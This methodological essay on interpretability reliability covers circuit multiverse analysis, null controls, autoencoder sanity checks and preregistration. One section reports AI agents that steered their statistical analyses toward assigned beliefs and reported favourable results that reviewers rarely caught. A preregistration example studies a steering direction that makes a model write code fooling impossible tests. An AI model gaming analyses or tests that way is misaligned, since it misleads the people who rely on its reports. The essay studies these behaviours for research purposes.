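*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied multiverse analysis to interpretability. The study used a grammatical task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and did not examine a psychological construct. Its results therefore don't bear directly on emotion or introspection, but they measure how much an interpretability finding can vary when only the analysis changes.

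A language model should complete "After Ana and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to" with "Ana". Researchers explain such behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of the network's internal connections that accounts for much of it. Software can search GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections for the ones that matter. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same software would reach the same conclusion, because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions.

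Mahale preregistered a grid of seven choices and took every option from published work. One of the seven search objectives crashed whenever it ran, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold for inclusion in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

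The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Here *N* is the number of specifications, *n* is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. If three of four specifications agree, *F* is 1 − (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 50%, because three of the six possible pairs differ.

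Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The specifications produced nine different statements, and the rate would have been 88.9% if all nine had been equally common. The most common statement, that the circuit is distributed and in the early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications. The second most common contradicts it, placing a sparse circuit in the late layers, and came from 28.5%.

Agreeing on a single choice in advance would not have helped much:

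| Choice that all analysts make the same way | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of how well a circuit performs | 4 | 59.4% |
| Way of disabling a connection | 7 | 70.1% |
| Quantity used to rank connections | 7 (6 ran) | 70.2% |
| Threshold for inclusion | 3 | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts used for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which picks the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

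The median pair of circuits had 4% of their connections in common, calculated as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. This overstates how much the circuits disagree, because they ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections and nearly four in five pairs differed in size. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 scores only 0.1%.

Size also accounts for much of the flip rate. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. That is still above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale set in advance, and analysts would disagree about early, middle or late layers in more than a quarter of pairs. With the original statements, flip rates were between 34% and 58% for circuits of up to 2,000 connections and zero for those of 5,000 or more,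 perhaps because the larger circuits are too big to single out any part of the network.

Mahale compared the real circuits with random sets of connections of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for real circuits and 42.3% for random ones, so the search does pick up something real. Pooling all sizes reversed the order, giving 73.2% for real circuits and 67.7% for random ones. This happened because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the network and so always produces the same statement, which lowers the pooled random rate. A multiverse in which some analyses steer with one latent and others with 200 would also need comparisons at equal size.

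### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits can share few connections and still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found this in five Pythia models, a family of small open language models. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, for example by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data, and extracted 75 circuits.

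Makou and colleagues found different-looking circuits for rare and common tokens, which many researchers would take as evidence of separate mechanisms. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens returned different circuits. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. When they trained small networks to follow two rules that did use different components, their tests detected the difference.

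If Mahale's circuits are interchangeable in the same way, the flip rate may only reflect which circuit the search happened to return. Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should get the same examples right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only .015.

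This reply is weaker than it looks. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. Circuits that barely perform the task will succeed on different examples whether or not they belong to the same mechanism. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on about 92% of examples. Their kappa was also low, but with so few errors, kappa depends mostly on whether the circuits failed on the same few examples. A more convincing test would keep only the accurate circuits and swap activations between them, as Makou and colleagues did.

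The statements remain unsupported even if the objection is right. If equivalent circuits can lie mainly in the early layers or mainly in the late ones, finding one doesn't show where the model performs the task.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects on behaviour. A team that runs a multiverse analysis of an emotion direction should therefore compare the directions' effects as well as the angles between them. If all the directions have the same effect, the claim about behaviour holds, but the team still hasn't shown that any one of them is the model's own representation of the emotion.

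### Ninety analyses of a fear direction

Suppose a team wants to claim that steering Gemma 2 27B with a fear direction makes it more cautious. It could cross four choices:

| Choice | Options | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 23, 27, 31, 35, 39 | Evenly spaced around the two-thirds point that Sofroniew's team used |
| Texts | Stories that avoid the emotion word; events paired with neutral twins; first-person sentences | Sofroniew's team; Keeman; Tagliabue and colleagues |
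| Cleaning | Subtract the grand mean; also remove the neutral components | Jeong; Sofroniew's team |
| Outcome | Shift in the log-probability of a cautious answer; share of cautious answers; caution of free text, as rated by a judge | Three common ways to measure a change in behaviour |

This gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 90 analyses. The layer and the texts are worth varying because the effect of steering can differ substantially with both, according to earlier work cited in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). The outcome measures can also disagree. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that a direction can shift the margin between two answers without changing which answer the model gives.

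Each set of texts has to be large enough to give a stable direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples vary so much that differences between types of prompt cannot be distinguished from noise, while vectors from 200 to 500 examples are almost identical from one sample to the next. Keeman's collection has only 24 full-strength texts per emotion, so the team would have to write more.

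The team could vary steering strength as a fifth choice, but it can instead fix the strength with a dose rule at each layer. To make the three outcomes comparable, the team could express each effect in standard deviations of the unsteered model's answers and set a minimum effect size, such as 0.2 standard deviations, before running anything.

The 90 results are far from independent because they come from only 30 directions, each scored in three ways. To estimate how much agreement to expect by chance, the team could shuffle the emotion labels among the texts, recompute all 30 directions, rescale them to their original lengths and steer again. A hundred shuffles would require computing 3,000 directions. That is much more work than rerunning regressions on hurricanes, but it is feasible with short prompts.

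If 86 of the 90 effects exceed the floor and shuffled labels almost never produce so many, the finding doesn't depend on any of the four choices. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports this kind of stability. It computed six measures of agreement between rankings, each on a scale from 0 to 1, under eight specifications, and none varied by more than .025. However, one of the alternatives changed only about 1% of the English data, so it could hardly have changed the results much, and its agreement with the others is weak evidence of stability.

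The team might instead find 30 effects above the floor, all from the stories, and 60 near zero. Reporting only that a third of the analyses support the claim would be accurate but would hide this pattern. The stories may contain something that the other texts lack, such as a character with no way out, or the other texts may convey fear too weakly. The team should limit its claim to directions extracted from stories and design an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. The arousal result in Gemma 2 was similarly split, since it depended on a single layer.

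The results could also scatter, with 40 effects above 0.2, 25 below −0.2, and no choice or combination of choices that explains the difference. Vaccaro's anchoring results scattered similarly, although some of the choices there may explain part of the spread. In the fear example, the team could report only the scatter. Averaging the 90 effects would produce a small positive number that describes none of them. The team would do better to improve its texts or its measure of caution.

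The usual plots can make these patterns hard to tell apart. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, note that a density plot of the estimates leaves out the analytic choices, and that a specification curve becomes unreadable with even a few decisions. They propose a decision tree showing only the choices that matter most. In the split above, the tree's first branch would separate the stories from the other texts.

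### Agents that search and agents that audit

AI agents can now write and run analyses in bulk, which makes it easier both to run a multiverse analysis and to hunt for a wanted result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents datasets on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They assigned each agent a belief about the answer in a short paragraph and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

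The agents' conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs, though nobody had asked for a particular result. They increasingly chose options that favoured their side over the rounds, then chose a final model that favoured it even more. On the immigration question, the two sides still disagreed, though by less, after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real link.

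Reviewers could not easily see the problem in the finished analyses. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The experts often disagreed with one another, so "defensible" is a looser standard than these percentages suggest. A run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The runs used statistical datasets rather than activations, but an agent could run the 90 fear analyses the same way and write a plausible justification for whichever gave the best result.

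The agents also logged every model they fitted, which human analysts rarely do. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues pooled the logs, added agents with no assigned belief, and kept the 4,392 specifications that passed review. About 71% of the estimates were negative and the rest positive. They then defined the *m*-value, which locates a reported result *t* within such a collection:

*m* = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*), P(*T* ≥ *t*)}

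*T* is the result of a specification drawn at random from the collection. An *m*-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis, unlike a *p*-value. A team that reported only the largest of its 90 fear effects would have an *m*-value of 2/90, or about .02.

Of 897 results that human teams reported on the immigration question, 13.5% had *m*-values below .05, whereas random reporting would produce 5%. Miao and colleagues regard the excess among significant results as consistent with substantial selective reporting. Part of it could have another cause, because *m*-values depend on the collection of analyses used for comparison, and about a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried.

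In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents only for auditing. One agent listed the possible choices in a published paper, a second rejected invalid options before any results existed, a third ran the remaining specifications, and a fourth checked the work. They audited ten papers from a management journal for tens of dollars each. In two of the ten, no valid specification gave a significant result in the published direction. Five papers stated explicitly that a result was robust, but their own data did not support this.

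Agents can also miss defensible analyses. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents test six hypotheses about financial markets, and the agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had. Different models also consistently favored particular measures. A team that asks an agent to list the analysis options for an emotion study should use more than one model and search the literature for options to add.

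### Who chooses the options

A multiverse gives a team less freedom to choose its result, but the team still chooses which analyses to include. If the fear effect appears only with stories, 30 of the 90 analyses support it. Adding two more sets of stories would raise the total to 150 analyses, of which 90, or 60%, would support it. Each new set might be defensible on its own, but most of the analyses would now support the claim without any new evidence that the effect extends beyond stories.

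A critic can do the reverse and add poor options until a sound finding looks fragile. Linde and colleagues describe a 2025 study that ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science are not robust. A critic of the study replied that many of the specifications violated basic statistical assumptions, and the estimates became more stable once most of the unjustified specifications were removed. So a team should justify each option before it sees the results, and say which options it rejected.

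The list of analyses to run leaves out some defensible options. Mahale could include only the methods in one software library, and at least one other defensible way of disabling connections was missing. Even a written plan leaves some choices open. When *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI analysts the documented specification of a human team, they still made different decisions wherever the document didn't specify what to do.

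A claim isn't proved just because most analyses support it. Linde and colleagues warn against an "illusion of probability", the impression that the most common estimate is the one most likely to be true. An estimate's frequency depends on which options the team listed, and the correct analysis can be in the minority or missing. For example, five layers spaced around a point two-thirds of the way through the network could all miss an effect that appears only in earlier layers, as the valence result did in Gemma-4-E4B.

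All 90 analyses could also share a flaw. Every set of texts in the fear design puts frightened people in frightening situations, so if Peiris is right that such vectors represent the situation, the analyses could all agree and the name "fear" would still be wrong. Testing more layers and cleaning rules would not reveal the error.

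## Testing the method where the construct is absent

A null control can reveal some errors that a multiverse analysis misses. Researchers run their analysis on a case where they know the construct is absent. If the analysis detects the construct there too, detecting it in the real model is weak evidence that the model has it.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels in the salmon that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some reached significance by chance.

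*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a 2018 language model, replacing its trained weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and correlated its activations at each layer with whether the review was positive. Although the network had never learned anything, some correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a probe classified the sentences better than chance.

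A correction for multiple tests removes that result, but the paper also reports one too strong for such a correction to remove. With 1,000 sentences, probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. Probes on 100 randomly initialised copies also did well, and the trained network was not significantly better than the copies at any layer.

A probe can succeed on a random network because each word gets the same random numbers every time it appears. "Awful" therefore leaves a similar trace in every review that contains it, and the probe can learn that the trace goes with negative reviews. The probe's accuracy is poor evidence of what BERT learned, because random layers also pass on some of the sentiment in the text. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies tended to grow in the later layers.

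The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample or random seed, or nobody corrected for the number of tests | Larger samples, repeated runs, corrections |
| Misspecification | A team describes an emotion with one direction when the network uses several | Reporting how much the best explanation leaves unexplained |
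| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible explanations fit equally well | More targeted interventions |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read sentiment, and the team claims that the network computes it | Null controls |

Correcting for multiple tests deals with only part of estimation error. Neither a correction nor a random network helps with non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deepest problem. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the output, and one who switches off A finds the same for B. Each could publish a different explanation that fits perfectly. To tell that both units matter, someone has to set A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0.

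### What each control rules out

Each null control removes something different from the analysis, so each one tests a different alternative explanation:

| Control | What it preserves | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Texts, architecture and analysis | The texts and architecture produce the result without any learning |
| Random directions of equal length | Size of the change to the activations | Any change of that size has the same effect |
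| Latents matched on firing rate | How often a latent is active, and ideally how strongly | Changing any equally active latent has the same effect |
| Shuffled labels | Texts, network and search | The search finds a score this high by chance |
| Token embeddings with no forward pass | The numbers the model stores for each token | The layers add nothing to the stored numbers |
| Word counts | Vocabulary of the texts | Vocabulary is enough, with no network at all |

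Small details can make a control too easy to beat. A team that uses random weights as a control has to decide whether to randomise the token embeddings as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which researchers used the activations of Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far beyond chance. But a team that compared its result only with guessing would have attributed to the layers geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

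Random directions also need to be chosen carefully, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction drawn uniformly at random mostly points where they hardly vary. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, instead drew random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations. It also fitted directions to shuffled labels, a stricter control because it tests whether the fitting procedure could produce the effect without any information about the construct.

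### Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels

Shuffled labels can also account for a search over many layers and latents. The procedure has five steps:

1. The team writes its search as one program that takes texts and labels and returns the best score across all layers and latents.
2. It runs the program on the real labels and records the best score.
3. It shuffles the labels among the texts and runs the whole program again, including any shortlisting or tuning of settings.
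4. It repeats the shuffle *B* times and keeps the best score from each run.
5. It calculates *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1), where *k* is the number of shuffled runs whose best score equals or exceeds the real one.

If 12 of 999 shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, *p* is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or .013. This formula controls the false-positive rate for any number of shuffles, but the smallest possible *p* is .048 with 20 shuffles and .0099 with 100.

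The comparison is fair because every shuffled analysis gets as many chances to find a high score as the real one. It also accounts for overlap between layers and latents, which makes a Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. To preserve the overlap between layers, the team has to use the same shuffle at every layer. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), a study of a protein model, looked for the point where five consecutive layers exceed a threshold. Such runs occur by chance more often when neighbouring layers resemble each other. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy that resemblance and make chance runs look too rare. The study also shuffled labels only within each protein, which preserved the differences between proteins. A team with pairs of frightening and neutral texts could do the equivalent by swapping labels within pairs.

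A common mistake is to choose the best latent on the real labels and then shuffle the labels for that latent alone, which doesn't account for the search that found it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) avoids this by using the same shortlist sizes, thresholds and stopping rule in every shuffled run as in the real one.

Repeating the search can take little compute if the probes use ridge regression. A ridge probe's predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so researchers can compute the matrix once per layer and reuse it for every shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, does this. For 24 layers, 1,000 shuffles and sets of 1,000 texts, the shuffles take seconds on a laptop. The same method doesn't work for logistic regression, which is a more common choice for probes.

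*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applied a shuffled search to the latents of an autoencoder. With the real labels, the largest difference in mean activation between two sets of texts was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. However, the study ranked its latents by a standardised score but ran the shuffles on the raw difference, because dividing by noise made standardised scores look larger under random labels than under real ones. The latent with the largest raw difference was only 15th in that ranking, so the shuffles did not repeat the search that chose the main latent. The main latent's raw difference of 11.87 is still far above what the shuffles usually produced, so the conclusion probably holds, but the change of score could have decided the result if the effect had been weaker.

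The choice of null can matter just as much. Hollowell asked whether instruction tuning changes the early and late layers of Gemma 2 in different ways, and searched for the split between layers that best separated the two groups. In the 2B models, the correlation between layers was higher by .620 within groups than between them. Hollowell then ran the search on two kinds of null data. With random numbers in place of the tuning changes, the largest separation at any model size was .051. With the real changes but shuffled layers, one of 2,000 runs reached .683. The result passes both tests (*p* = .001 on the shuffled layers), but it looks much more secure against the random numbers because they lack the correlations between real layers.

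### Autoencoders with little or nothing to learn from

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its latents are easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models, on models with random weights, and on a control that kept the trained weights but gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent, then used that description to judge which highlighted words in other texts had activated the latent.

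In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Trained and random networks differed more in the smallest model. The control had trained layers but no consistent numbers for each word. The random networks had those consistent numbers, though their layers were untrained, so much of the apparent meaning in a random network probably comes from the words themselves.

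Heap and colleagues did separate the networks with another measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, they responded to a wider range in later layers. So a latent that activates only on the word "sad", even if accurately described, is of a kind that random networks can also produce. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average scores for descriptions cannot establish that autoencoders learn something more from trained models, not that they learn nothing more.

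In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, they fixed the directions that latents write to the activations at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each latent becomes active. In a third, they let the directions change during training but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least .8 with its random starting point.

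In its main comparison, the paper reports that the baselines "match" normal autoencoders, scoring .87 against .90 for interpretability, .69 against .72 for reading a concept from a single latent, and .73 against .72 for editing facts. The match on editing comes from the version whose directions could move. A direction with a cosine of .8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its own length, so it is far from random. With fixed directions or fixed activation weights, editing scores were about .57 to .63. With fixed activation weights, only about 30% of latents scored above .7 for interpretability. Learning therefore improves some of these scores.

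The result for single latents is more worrying for a team looking for an emotion. At one setting, an autoencoder with fixed random directions and a fully trained one both scored .70, where guessing would score .50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 latents in each autoencoder, some will correlate with a concept by chance. The trained network's activations also contain information about the concept, and the autoencoder with fixed directions could still learn when each latent should be active. Finding one latent that tracks sadness is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a matching unit.

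Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders could recover directions known to be present. They built artificial activations from 3,200 directions and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common. If a search for a rare emotional state scores low, the autoencoder may likewise have missed it.

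### How much the words explain

A simple explanation for the valence result in the emotion studies is that pleasant stories contain pleasant words. Hollowell tested this by building emotion vectors for Gemma 2 27B from its token-embedding table, which holds the numbers the model assigns to each token before any layer runs. Hollowell averaged these numbers over the same stories, subtracted the grand mean, and cleaned the vectors as before.

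The later study repeated the baseline in each of six Gemma 2 models. Hollowell found that valence correlated with human ratings at .48 to .51 in the embedding table and .71 to .78 at the analysis layer. The first component therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variance in rated valence before the network does any processing, and half to three-fifths at the analysis layer. For arousal, the correlations were .12 to .18 in the table, none of them significant, and .36 to .67 at the analysis layer. The arousal result is weaker overall and depends on the layer, but a larger share of it than of the valence result seems to come from the network's calculations.

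How a team cleans its baseline can change what it concludes. Without the step that removes components of neutral text, the valence correlation in the embedding table was between .03 and .07 in the 2B and 9B models and .38 in the 27B models. A team that cleaned its main vectors but not its baseline could have reported that, in the smaller models, valence was almost absent from the embeddings and the layers created nearly all of it. Even when both are cleaned the same way, the baseline does not show whether the layers carry the same direction forward or build a new one that tracks the same ratings.

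Word counts explain another result almost completely. Hollowell used four-fifths of the emotions to fit a rotation from one model's emotion vectors to another's, then used the rotation to predict the vectors for the remaining emotions. A prediction counted as correct if the closest of the other model's 171 emotion vectors was the one for the same emotion. Every prediction from the 2B base model to the 27B base model was correct, and none of 10,000 runs with shuffled emotions did as well. When the two models' vectors came from stories on different topics, 87% to 92% of predictions were still correct.

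Hollowell then ran the same matching task on word counts from the two sets of stories, with no network or rotation. This was correct about 88% of the time in each direction, and removing the emotion words made no difference. The finding easily passes a shuffled-label control (*p* = .0001), but that control alone would not have revealed that vocabulary can account for most or all of the success across topics. Hollowell acknowledges that this limits what the matching test can show about the models.

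### Latents that beat the controls and fail a later test

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often a latent that looks meaningful also has the expected effect. The researchers trained autoencoders at two layers in each of two Pythia models. They named each latent after the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the name if that token was more than four times as common as usual. Concepts like these are much simpler than emotions, so it is easier to say what a latent should do.

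The paper first tested the rule on four kinds of null at each layer: a random direction, a latent with scrambled coordinates, a noisy copy of a real latent and a latent that was almost never active. The rule rejected all 16. This is a small test, since a rule that accepted one null in six would still reject all 16 about 5% of the time. According to the paper, even the noisy copies had lost most of the original latents' association with their tokens, so they were not hard to reject.

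The researchers then took the 150 latents with the strongest associations at each layer and removed them one at a time on new text. If the name was right, removing a latent should make its token harder to predict and affect other tokens less. For each latent they calculated

*S* = (Δ*L*<sub>C</sub> − Δ*L*<sub>other</sub>) / SE

where Δ*L*<sub>C</sub> is the increase in prediction error for the named token, Δ*L*<sub>other</sub> the increase elsewhere, and SE the standard error of the difference. A latent passed if *S* exceeded 1.96 and the error for its own token rose. For comparison, they removed other latents that were active about as often and as strongly but had different names.

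Of the 405 latents with enough data and a suitable comparison, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the matched latents. So the names are informative, and the effect is not just a result of removing an active latent. But more than half of the 405 latents did not have the predicted effect, even though they had passed the naming rule.

Some of those failures may come from flaws in the removal test. To check it, the researchers removed directions they had calculated to affect the named token. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the latents passed. In the larger model, removing the directions often had the wrong effect, so a latent's failure there is hard to interpret. The directions are also easier to detect than an ordinary latent, because the researchers chose them for their effect. When the researchers instead activated latents where those latents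 are normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests, so a latent that fails under one kind of intervention can pass under another.

The same paper describes a measure that does accept nulls. Researchers often compare two networks with linear centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly they arrange the same inputs. Randomly rotating the proposed mapping from one network to the other makes it wrong but doesn't change the score. A rule that accepted mappings with either a high alignment score or an accurate reconstruction passed 12 of 20 nulls in Pythia. The researchers then changed the activations in one network, carried the change across with the mapping and compared the effects on the outputs. This test rejected every null and accepted the correct mapping in all four cases. Rotation also leaves the cosines between emotion vectors unchanged, so finding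 that two models arrange 171 emotions alike doesn't show whether a fear vector carried from one to the other would have the same effect.

### Why the name can still be wrong

Suppose a latent is more active on frightening stories than on neutral ones, and no search with shuffled labels finds a difference as large. Shuffling breaks the labels' link with fear, but also their link with danger, darkness and characters who have no way out. The latent would therefore get the same *p*-value whether it represented confinement or fear. The result is evidence that the latent detects some difference between the two sets of stories, but the test can't identify which one.

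The other controls also cannot show whether a direction is named correctly. A result that disappears in a random network probably depends on training, but training could have taught the model about a situation, such as confinement, rather than the emotion. A steering effect larger than that of random directions shows that the direction matters, but the effect would be the same whether the vector was named "pain" or "worthlessness". *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* states that rejecting its null hypothesis does not prove "semantic correctness". Testing the name requires matched texts that keep the situation the same and change the emotion.

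Steering can also show that a latent's label is wrong. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* argues that a label based on the texts where a latent is most active may describe when the latent is active rather than what it controls. In one experiment, 38.3% of a model's answers contained a disclaimer without steering. Suppressing a latent reduced this to 0%, but amplifying the same latent also reduced it, to 13.3%. The suppression result alone would have suggested that the latent produces disclaimers.

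## Writing down predictions before inspecting activations

A team can run every null control and still decide, after seeing the results, which controls to report and how large an effect had to be to count. Preregistration commits the team to those decisions in a dated plan before it sees the results. It can't make a bad measure valid, but it lets readers distinguish predictions from patterns the team noticed during the analysis.

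### What a plan has to settle

A team that wants to preregister a study of this kind has nine things to write down:

1. The construct and its rivals. The team defines the construct and lists whatever else could produce the same result, such as the characters' situation or general unpleasantness.
2. The texts. The team includes every prompt word for word, or the exact instructions for generating the texts, and gives the number of texts.
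3. The layer. The team gives a rule that picks out one layer, including how to round and whether to count from zero.
4. The selection rule. For a direction, this is the formula and the cleaning step. For latents, it is the score, the cut-off and the number to keep.
5. The outcome. The team names one main measure, with its scoring rule and the version and prompt of any model that acts as judge.
6. The effect-size floor.
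7. The correction for multiple tests, with a list of the tests it covers.
8. The exclusions. The team decides which texts and answers it will drop and how it will count refusals and garbled text.
9. The result that would count against the claim.

A plan can easily leave out what result would count against the claim, but a team that can't name such a result doesn't yet have a test. Before filing the plan, the team can check that its code works by running it with shuffled labels, which doesn't reveal the real result.

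Plans often leave more choices open than the researchers who wrote them realise. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared 53 plans written on a form with 26 detailed questions with 53 written on a form with little guidance. They scored each plan from 0 to 3 on how tightly it restricted each of 29 common choices, giving a 3 only if the researchers had explicitly said they would do nothing else. The plans on the detailed form did better, with a Cliff's delta of .49, which means that a randomly chosen plan from that group was 49 percentage points more likely to score higher than a randomly chosen plan from the other group than to score lower. Neither form closed off every choice. Two people reading the same plan agreed on how many hypotheses it contained only 14% of the time.

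The detailed form may not fully explain the result, because researchers chose their own form, staff at the Center for Open Science checked the detailed plans for completeness, and researchers who filed one could win $1,000. The examples from Bakker and colleagues are still useful. They point out that "We will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale" leaves a researcher free to drop some of the questions or combine them in another way. "We will steer about two-thirds of the way through the network" similarly leaves the exact layer open.

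Vaccaro has written a preregistration form for experiments with AI agents. It has fields for the exact model version, the full prompts, the generation settings, the judge's prompt and the treatment of refusals. For models with public weights, researchers also record which copy of the weights they used and whether it was compressed. Vaccaro designed the form for behavioural experiments, so a team that studies a network's internals has to add fields for the layer, token positions, latents and steering strength.

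### A plan for a desperation direction

Suppose a team wants to claim that a "desperation" direction makes the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B more likely to cheat, as Anthropic reported for Claude. The plan could fit on one page:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Construct | A frantic search for a way out, as distinct from being in a situation that has none |
| Rivals | The situation itself; general unpleasantness; any change of the same size |
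| Texts | 1,200 stories, 300 each about characters who are trapped and desperate, trapped and sad, trapped and composed, or free and composed. Two models write half of each set |
| Layer | 31, counting from zero (two-thirds of 46, rounded). Layers 27 and 35 serve as checks |
| Directions | Desperation: trapped and desperate minus trapped and composed. Sadness: trapped and sad minus trapped and composed. Situation: trapped and composed minus free and composed. Also 20 random directions, each used on 20 tasks. All have equal length |
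| Strength | The highest at which at least 95% of answers to 100 unrelated requests stay coherent under every direction |
| Outcome | Share of 400 coding tasks, all with impossible tests, on which the model writes code that fools the tests |
| Floor | A lead of 10 percentage points |
| Correction | None for the three main comparisons; Holm for six checks |
| Exclusions | Replace stories that name the emotion before recording any activations. Drop no tasks. Count garbled answers as not cheating |
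| Conditions for a valid test | The unsteered model cheats on 10% to 70% of tasks, and the desperation direction separates desperate from composed characters in 100 further stories with an AUC of at least .80 |

The team compares desperation with the situation direction, the sadness direction and the random directions, and it commits to one of three conclusions:

| Conclusion | Result | What the team will report |
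|---|---|---|
| Support | Desperation leads all three by at least 10 points, and each 95% interval lies above zero | The direction increases cheating, and none of the three rivals accounts for the increase |
| Failure | For at least one comparison, the whole 95% interval lies below 10 points | The claim fails, and the team names the rival it could not rule out |
| Unclear | Anything else, or an invalid test | No claim either way. The team publishes the results and files a new plan for new tasks |

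The model attempts each task once with each kind of direction, so every comparison uses the same tasks. If 30% of tasks switch between cheating and not cheating from one direction to the other, a 95% interval extends about 5.3 points on either side of the measured lead. If the true lead over each of the three rivals is 15 points, the team would then find support at least 91% of the time.

Suppose the model cheats on 41% of tasks when steered with desperation, 24% with random directions, 27% with sadness and 34% with the situation direction. Desperation leads the situation direction by only 7 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 12.3. A team without a plan would probably report this significant difference (*p* ≈ .01) as a success, but under the plan the result is unclear. If the situation figure were 38%, the lead would be 3 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 8.4, and the claim would fail.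 The desperation direction might still cause cheating, but the team could not say that desperation has much more effect than being trapped.

The three main comparisons need no correction because all three must succeed, and chance is less likely to produce three successes than one. The six checks do need correction, because a team could be tempted to single out whichever one succeeds. They repeat the comparison with random directions at the two other layers, at half and double the strength, and with each writer's stories alone. Under the Holm correction, the team ranks the six *p*-values and compares the smallest with .05/6, the next with .05/5 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

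### Showing when the team wrote the plan

A plan is only useful if readers can trust its date. Teams have three common ways to fix it:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a public registry, such as OSF Registries | An independent organisation held this exact text on that date. Readers can find the plan even if the team never publishes the study | Whether the team had already run the model |
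| Commit in a code repository | The exact text and its place in a sequence of changes | The date, unless the host or an archive recorded the upload, because an author can set the date of a commit and rewrite the sequence |
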